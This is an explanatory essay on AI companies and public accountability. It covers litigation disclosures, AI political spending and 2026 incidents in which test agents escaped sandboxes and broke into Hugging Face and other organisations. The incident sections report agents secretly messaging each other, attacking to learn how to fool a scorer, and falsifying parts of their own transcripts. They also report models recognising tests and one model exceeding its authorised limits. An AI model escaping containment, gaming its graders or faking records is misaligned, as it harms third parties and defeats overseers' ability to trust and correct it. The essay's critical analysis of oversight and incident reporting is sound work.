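Handing a document to the other side in a lawsuit can lead other people to it, even though this does not make it public. Brockman's private journal came to light in Musk's case. In March 2026 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to produce it in separate copyright lawsuits, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows such cases. In May she also ordered the company to hand over testimony from Musk's case, including Altman's and Brockman's. She thought it might reveal inconsistencies in how OpenAI described the commercial nature of its use of copyrighted work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

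By then Musk had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found, after about two hours of deliberation, that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI had argued that he had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk complained that nobody had ruled on the merits and said he would appeal, according to the Free Press Journal. He was right that nobody had, so the verdict neither supports his claim that Altman and Brockman stole a charity nor clears them of it.

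As a rival, Musk had a reason to choose the most damaging emails and present them in the worst light. OpenAI could supply the rest of a conversation in court, but people who read only the exhibits reported in the news should still look for the replies, such as Altman's in 2017.

### Who pays for safety groups and for reporting

Philanthropy supports much of the outside work on AI safety and some of the journalism about it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. Its funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that also supports many AI safety research and policy groups. Most of the foundation's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic.

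These ties probably affect which subjects reporters cover. A grant for reporting on AI will produce more stories about AI, and a funder worried about catastrophe may favour applicants who share that worry. Reporters may also look less hard at the groups their funder supports. But the ties give reporters no reason to invent facts about OpenAI, and editors at the host newsroom still decide what to publish. When several organisations with the same main donor endorse a claim, their endorsements should not count as fully independent.

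A newsroom can deal with part of this by stating in each relevant article who pays for the reporter, and by barring the funder from choosing stories or reading them before publication. Neither step changes which subjects attract grants, so a newsroom that wants to cover other subjects has to pay for that work itself.

Publishers also have commercial ties to AI companies. Vox Media, which owns Vox and The Verge, agreed to license its content to OpenAI in May 2024, the same month that Vox exposed the exit agreements. The New York Times, which published Kokotajlo's warnings, is suing OpenAI for damages over copyright infringement. Both publishers printed stories that embarrassed OpenAI, and the main facts proved correct. These interests give readers a reason to check what evidence a story gives and whether the company had a chance to reply.

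### The political committees

Far more money went into elections. Two rival networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, tried to influence the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of federal rules for AI. Its backers include Brockman and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm holds a large stake in OpenAI. Public First, whose main fundraising group is Public First Action, supports stricter oversight. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and had given $40 million in all by September, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

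Most of the figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million in the second half of 2025 | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
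| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

The win rates are weak evidence of which side voters preferred, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent about $8 million opposing him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Public First also helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, to the House of Representatives.

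The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasise that they are separate from these committees. It also reports that OpenAI's policy chief was said to have helped conceive Leading the Future. Brockman donated personally, whereas Anthropic gave as a company, so Anthropic's link to a committee is easier to document than OpenAI's.

The committees' advertisements often make no claims about AI, so it makes little sense to ask whether those claims are true. Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about subjects such as immigration and the economy, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The name of Public First's affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC, does not mention AI either. The politicians are the ones at risk of capture, because they may come to depend on one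 side's money or fear the other's.

Voters would learn more if each advertisement named the largest donors and their industry, but the donor lists are incomplete on both sides. Public First received millions from undisclosed donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that can run advertisements on issues without disclosing its donors. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which campaigns for limits on political money, told The New Republic that he would rather none of these committees existed, but since they do, he prefers that some of the money support regulation.

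### Whether safety warnings serve the companies that give them

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pigman (2026) reported in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*. Regulatory capture means an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. On this view, large AI companies exaggerate dangers to get rules that only they can afford to follow. Anthropic said it was donating because vast sums had gone to groups that opposed efforts to prepare people for AI's risks.

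The economic logic behind the charge is sound. A rule that requires expensive testing costs a company about the same whether it has a hundred customers or a million, so it burdens small competitors more. Established companies also have the staff to help legislators draft a bill, and may propose terms that fit what they already do. Critics who read Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill in October 2026 had similar suspicions about the company.

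SB 53 is a poor example, however, because its main duties fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and small start-ups do not have to publish a framework. The charge also does not explain why people with no company to protect give similar warnings, or why Kokotajlo was willing to give up his equity to speak freely. Sacks's opponents can make a similar accusation, since several of Leading the Future's main donors own stakes in AI companies that would benefit from lighter rules.

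A company's interest matters more when it proposes a remedy than when it reports a danger. If Anthropic reports that a model can break into computers, an outside tester with enough access can check the claim. But a test cannot show whether a proposed rule would reduce that risk fairly or mostly keep out competitors. Judging that requires reading the bill to see whom it covers, what it would cost them and whether the company backing it would have to change anything.

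In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53 to raise safety standards across the industry. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought the company might want to prevent a catastrophe but could also gain a "regulatory moat" against competitors. The following month, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to meet the law's existing requirements.

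## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: who told the public, and when

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems. In most of the known cases, the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a developer gives a model a practice target to see whether it can break in. Developers switch off some of the model's usual safeguards for these tests to measure everything it can do. They rely instead on a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. Some agents found a way out of the sandbox, and others could reach the internet because someone had set up the sandbox wrongly.

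One of these break-ins, at Hugging Face, led to California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, told the public about the intrusion before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Anthropic announced its own cases, while reporters revealed Meta's and Google's before the companies did.

### The victim that published first

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It had reported the attack to the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely available one without restrictions. Most readers would have assumed that the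 attacker was a criminal rather than a company testing its own product.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to strange activity on the company's own systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials the agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026) worked out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, from a talk OpenAI gave in August, that this was how the company learned it was probably responsible.

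OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. It had found the credentials without help, so it would probably have contacted Hugging Face in any case. Whether it would also have told the public is harder to know. By then Hugging Face had published its account and gone to the police, so by staying silent OpenAI would have let them look for an attacker it had already identified.

OpenAI (2026) made the first statement, which credited its own security team with discovering the activity. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement left out earlier alerts that OpenAI's staff had already dealt with. The company called its findings preliminary and added to them over the next five weeks. On 28 July it disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. On 5 August it told a security conference that agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The full technical report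 followed on 26 August.

### The warnings before the attack

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training discovered in May that they could leave each other notes in an internal store of software packages. Some also reached the internet when they should not have been able to. An internal team noticed both behaviours around 26 May.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the package store crashed, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. The company took that copy of the store offline, closed the routes it knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

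OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It conceded that, with hindsight, some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

These weeks matter more than the one day OpenAI took to make a public statement after discovering that it was responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI could ask why tests had resumed so soon after agents had taken over part of its network. OpenAI had told the software's maker about a flaw, which is good practice, but that did not require it to explain how its agents had been behaving.

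### Anthropic's search through its old tests

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it told the affected organisations, except one that it still had not reached when it published its findings on 30 July.

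The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But the environment, which belonged to the outside testing company Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

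The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and without its review they might never have found out. Anthropic says it began the review because of OpenAI's statement, so one company's disclosure led to another's. Anthropic also encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

Anthropic's account was detailed and included some unflattering facts, such as that one of its older models carried on after recognising that its target was real. But the company also chose how to interpret its findings. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It also listed differences between its case and OpenAI's, most of them in its own favour. These differences may well be real, but Anthropic did not name the victims, so reporters could not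 ask them for their side.

### Meta, Google and the Australian portal

The Meta case became public when unnamed people familiar with the matter told The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company during a test. One of them said the model had changed the other company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. The sources blamed an error in setting up the sandbox and said Irregular had worked on the test.

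Meta then confirmed the break-in. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates the confirmation to Wednesday 5 August, although Fortune (2026) dates the original story to the Thursday. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". It remains unclear when the break-in happened or how long Meta had known about it. Meta might have been preparing its own announcement, but the reporters' sources had already supplied much of what the public learned.

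Google's case took longer to emerge. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, during another test run by Irregular, but Google confirmed this only in September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Willison (2026) noted that Irregular had also been involved in incidents at the other three developers. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, which gave the testing company reason to check its work for other clients. Because Irregular worked for several developers, it was more likely than any one of them to see a pattern, but it could lose a client by telling the public about that client's accident.

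The remaining case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents entered one of Medicare's online portals in June, and the public heard about it in September. On 28 July, OpenAI had written that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. That statement covered only what its review had found by then and did not rule out smaller intrusions.

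### How long each disclosure took

The table shows how many days passed between each break-in and the first public account of it, and between the developer's discovery and its own statement. Where only the month is public, the table gives a range. A dash marks a date that is missing or uncertain.

| Break-in | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who disclosed it, and when | Days from break-in to disclosure | Days from developer's discovery to its statement |
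|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 3 for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI | 1 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest | 6 |
| Unnamed company (Meta) | – | – | Press, then Meta, early August | – | – |
| Three companies (Google) | May | – | Press, then Google, September | 96–147 | – |
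| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | – | September | 63–121 | – |

Hugging Face, the victim, was by far the fastest to tell the public. It had customers to warn and little to gain from waiting, and it had noticed the intrusion soon after it happened. But victims can report only what they notice, and at least two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. Victims also usually can't tell what caused an attack, because the developer holds the records of what its agents were doing and why.

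Developers know the cause once they look, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published within a week of finding out. In the Meta and Google cases, the most important date, when the company found out, is missing. Google may have learned of its May incident only in September, in which case its delay was a failure to check, or it may have learned in May and kept quiet for months.

The press can shorten that kind of silence, because a company usually has to confirm or deny a specific story. But reporters need someone willing to talk, and they seldom have the transcripts. Governments have also disclosed incidents of their own. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, released a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cybersecurity testing. A government may also be the victim, as in Australia. It then has a duty to the people whose data is at stake, but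 it may also want to avoid embarrassment.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine part of the evidence: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

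According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts on their first visit, which recorded what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote out. It added about 200 more before the visit ended, along with a copy of the agents' message board. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much was missing. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

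The investigators then asked for a wider set of records but offered to go ahead without it if they could state the limitation. OpenAI chose the quicker option. During the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their evidence was by taking a random sample of messages from the board, picking out the 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looking for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the authors in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

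OpenAI then invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. This time they sampled 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and identified a likely author for six more. They concluded that their transcripts now covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the week of the attack.

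It was only on their third visit that the investigators learned, from the extra evidence, that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the records, but it did so after the investigators had shown that the earlier selection was inadequate. Less persistent or less technically skilled investigators might have accepted the first 280 transcripts.

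### What the investigators could not see or publish

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of it. This left out the first messages in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. Several other subjects were out of scope:

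- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced it
- how far the security breach had spread
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were any good

A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI would probably most want answers to the last of these.

The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of records. They could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the attack. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. In October OpenAI dismissed staff who had worked with METR, which could make other employees warier of helping a later inquiry.

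The three investigators could not read all the material, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They checked what they could by hand, but could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They acknowledge that relying on the model is a serious weakness in their report.

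OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. It also removed details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators said that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful because it would be hard for them to take back, but readers have to trust their judgement of what was important.

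The investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their substantive claims. The admission makes the report more believable, but it also shows why a voluntary inquiry is not fully independent even when no money changes hands.

### What their report added

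METR and Redwood published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood's investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. The two reports are best read together, since OpenAI's covers the missed warnings and the damage, while METR and Redwood's concentrates on the agents' behaviour.

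They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. These agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part mostly because they thought it would help the group. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though a handful had briefly considered it.

The report also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. But many of their tasks were impossible to complete in the required way, and the agents believed the automatic scorer would check how they had reached each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched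 on that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

This is more worrying than copying an answer sheet, because some of the agents' schemes involved altering the records that people use to supervise them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that an agent had faked, though this is not the share of agents that successfully hid the attack from OpenAI. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. The investigators found no case in which an agent had rewritten its earlier history.

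OpenAI's staff had far better access to the evidence and might have reached the same conclusions. But a developer has a reason to prefer the simpler explanation that its agents were cheating on a test. Outsiders could examine the agents' motives without having to defend the company's training methods, although OpenAI could still comment on the tone and emphasis of what they wrote.

### Access agreements in October

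In July, Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR. METR would get all the transcripts of Anthropic's incidents and be able to run the relevant models, which it had not been able to do with OpenAI's research model. About a month later, Anthropic still described the review as a plan. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR access, and OpenAI agreed to a pilot.

Both arrangements allow exclusions and redactions, so their value will depend on the details that mattered in August. An evaluator that could choose its own dates could have followed the agents' messages back to May. One that could search the records itself would not have had to wait until a third visit to see most of them. Redacting a victim's name or an unfixed security flaw is easy to justify. Redacting how a model was trained may protect a trade secret, but it may also hide the cause of the problem.

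Standing access would have another advantage if it covered ordinary work as well as accidents. METR came to OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack, at the company's invitation. An evaluator already in place on 5 July might have heard that agents had taken over the package store and asked whether it was safe to resume testing. But it could have done little more than ask unless the agreement also let it tell someone outside the company.

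### The report about GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anyone can see whether a model is late, but a company may have several reasons for delaying it, and only someone with the test results can say why it did. Without those results, outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem was or whether OpenAI has since fixed it.

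When a company cancels a release, there is also no victim to report the problem, so the public depends on the company or a source inside it to find out. If the report is right, OpenAI made the cautious choice. The leak may make its staff less willing to write down their doubts, but the public has a fair interest in knowing that a developer built a model it could not trust to stay within limits.

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

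Developers have some good reasons to delay publication. They need to find out what happened, warn the victims and give software makers time to close security holes. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. An early account may also be wrong, as OpenAI's was about the agents' motive. These reasons can justify days or sometimes weeks of public silence, but they do not explain why developers should tell governments nothing in the meantime.

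In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that the country could not wait for "a more consequential incident" before setting federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and proposed compulsory inquiries for incidents above a set severity, modeled on the American board that investigates plane crashes, which has full access and controls its own reports.

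Legally compelling companies to cooperate would deal with the problem in METR's footnote. Investigators who need a company's invitation have to consider whether they will be invited back, whereas a company could not refuse an official inquiry because it disliked the last report. But the law would have to say which incidents count. If it covered every odd action by an agent in a test, officials would receive thousands of trivial reports and might overlook the important ones.

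A rule that covered only break-ins at other organisations would have prompted a report too late to help Hugging Face. A report would have been most useful on 5 July, when OpenAI's agents had taken over part of the company's own network but had not yet attacked anyone else in this incident. If OpenAI had been required to report such an escape to officials confidentially before resuming tests, the report would not have exposed a security flaw to the public. It might not have prevented the attack, since officials would have had only a few days to understand something that OpenAI's own leaders had missed, but someone without a stake in the testing schedule could have asked for a pause.

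A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would have made little difference to Anthropic, which did not know of any break-in until at least 85 days after the earliest one. Such a deadline could also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. A reporting law would therefore need to require developers to keep their test records and search them regularly. This seems manageable, since Anthropic found all three of its incidents within about a day of starting to look.

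## Public alarm: the Q* report of 2023 and Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026

A warning about what AI may do in future leaves much less to examine than an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents left transcripts that investigators could read. The public therefore has to judge such a warning partly by who is giving it. Two warnings from inside AI companies caused wide alarm. In November 2023, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI researchers had written to their board about a dangerous discovery related to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, under his own name, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

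### The letter about Q*

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 with very little explanation. He returned within days, after more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported a possible reason for the dismissal on 22 November. Two people familiar with the matter said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources called the letter and the algorithm key developments before Altman's removal.

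According to the sources, Q* could solve only grade-school mathematical problems, even when given a lot of computing power. Some researchers found this exciting because the language models of 2023 wrote plausible sentences but were unreliable at arithmetic. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so a system that gets it right every time may be reasoning in a way that could later extend to harder problems.

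Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. OpenAI declined to comment. One source said that the company had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff, but a spokesperson said the message had alerted staff to press stories without commenting on their accuracy. The Verge then quoted a person who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that real information had got out but doesn't show what it was.

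The Reuters report also exists in two wordings. In one copy of *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), the researchers "sent" the board a letter, while in the copy quoted above they "wrote" one. The second wording would still be true if the letter never arrived. Reuters may have changed the verb for that reason, or an editor may have just preferred it.

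### How the Q* story grew

The South China Morning Post's *Before CEO Altman’s firing, OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough*, a Reuters story, reported that "some researchers" believed Q* could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. *Media*, a retelling on the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, attributed this belief to "many employees" and said the board itself had acknowledged the project in a memo. ForkLog did keep the useful qualification, missed by many readers, that the researchers' letter to the board was only one item on a long list of the board's grievances.

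Other people tried to work out the method from its name. According to _Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough_, a post on a forum for effective altruists, they guessed that it combined Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. The post also said the story had been refuted, which was too strong, since one anonymous source had contradicted two others.

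By the following spring, some of the guesses were being reported as fact. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Q* as a component first used in GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. The article also raised the possibility that the two dismissed researchers had leaked the Q* story, although, according to the article, nobody outside OpenAI knew what they were alleged to have leaked.

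Later reporting suggests the project was real. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. That September the company released o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and the press widely identified it as the result of the Strawberry project. Models of this type have since become standard. The researchers who were excited about school-level arithmetic in 2023 seem to have recognised an important advance early, although nothing Reuters described was dangerous in itself.

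The claim about Altman's dismissal has held up less well. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a board that had come to distrust him. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, also concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not worries about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, so the question remains open, but no strong evidence has since appeared that Q* led the board to act.

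The two sources were anonymous, so readers could not ask them whether they had read the letter or which side they had taken in the boardroom dispute. No one could check with them, either, when later versions of the story went beyond what they had said.

### What Coxon had seen

Coxon was a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns patterns from huge amounts of data. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

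Coxon's direct observations were mostly about his colleagues. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. At Anthropic, he said, people understood the risks but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would behave responsibly. He had also heard executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they toned down for the press. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

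In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that models' awareness of being tested had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

Coxon told Axios in the same interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He had also found its safety efforts sincere, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which drew on his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. Both statements favoured the company and were among the most specific he made about it. Someone who read only that Anthropic was gambling with their life would probably have assumed that it was compromising safety and that its efforts were insincere.

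Some of the coverage also exaggerated his experience. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, correctly reported that he had spent a total of three years at the two companies, but Fortune's headline for it said he had quit over what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", when he had been at Anthropic for four months.

### What he inferred, and what he forecast

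Coxon inferred that safety would suffer because the companies were competing. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios. He concluded that no company could responsibly build AI with superhuman abilities without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, and an outsider who knew the industry could have made it. Coxon knew better than an outsider how strong the pressure felt, but he had not yet seen it make safety worse.

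His forecasts went much further. He expected superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In October he told New York's city council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path, and that extinction could follow. This was a stronger claim than his September statement, which was mainly about what others in the industry believed. He had trained models for three years and had a good view of how fast they were improving, but no one had experience of the systems he was forecasting.

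Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, so the slowdown he wanted could also cost him money. These are signs that he was sincere, not that he was right, and the same is true of Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

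Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said researchers had only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Joe Benton, also on Anthropic's safety staff, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down.

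These replies, from named people in a position to know, confirmed one part of what Coxon had said, that people building AI feared it could kill everyone. They made it much harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled employee or his claim as an invention. But several people sharing a fear does not amount to several independent pieces of evidence that it is justified, especially when they work together and read the same research.

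Hubinger did not show how he arrived at his figure of more than 10%. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 10% when the question specified people losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure was therefore not unusual in his field, but the survey answers were also opinions.

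His remark about the missing plan was more useful because it described his employer's present position. Anthropic could have contradicted it by publishing a plan. The remark was also awkward for an employee to write while the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Investors might like to hear that a product is powerful, but it is difficult to see why they would want to hear that nobody knows how to control its successors. The remark therefore seems to fit poorly with the usual suspicion that AI companies exaggerate danger to make their products seem powerful.

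### The critics

Some reporters thought Coxon had disclosed almost nothing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that he had offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, so regulators had nothing to act on. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and thought this would lead to bad policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no non-public information about either company.

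Krietzberg was using a narrow meaning of whistleblowing, but he was mostly right on the facts. Coxon leaked no documents and identified no broken rule. He also said he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety, and if that was true, he had no such failing to report.

Forlini's complaint that Coxon offered no remedy was less fair. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates his thread into Turkish, includes his view that the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American labs to agree on a common pace. He added that preventing a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. That is a remedy, although he did not explain how anyone would enforce it. Forlini gave him credit for giving up equity, and thought his lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

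Meredith Whittaker, who is president of the encrypted messaging service Signal and earlier helped to organise the protests at Google, objects to extinction warnings in general. According to Kurir's *Šefica Signala odbija slabljenje enkripcije*, a Serbian account of an interview that does not mention Coxon, she thinks the warnings lack a firm scientific basis. She worries more about people trusting systems whose limits they do not understand. Her example is a chatbot in American intelligence that reportedly invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, which contributed to preparations for a possible military response.

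Her objection applies well to Coxon's forecasts, since no experiment has established a probability of extinction, but less well to his observations about models recognising tests, which other researchers can measure. Her own example shares a weakness with some of his claims, because people outside the intelligence services cannot easily check what the chatbot wrote or how close anyone came to acting on it.

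### The warnings that came first

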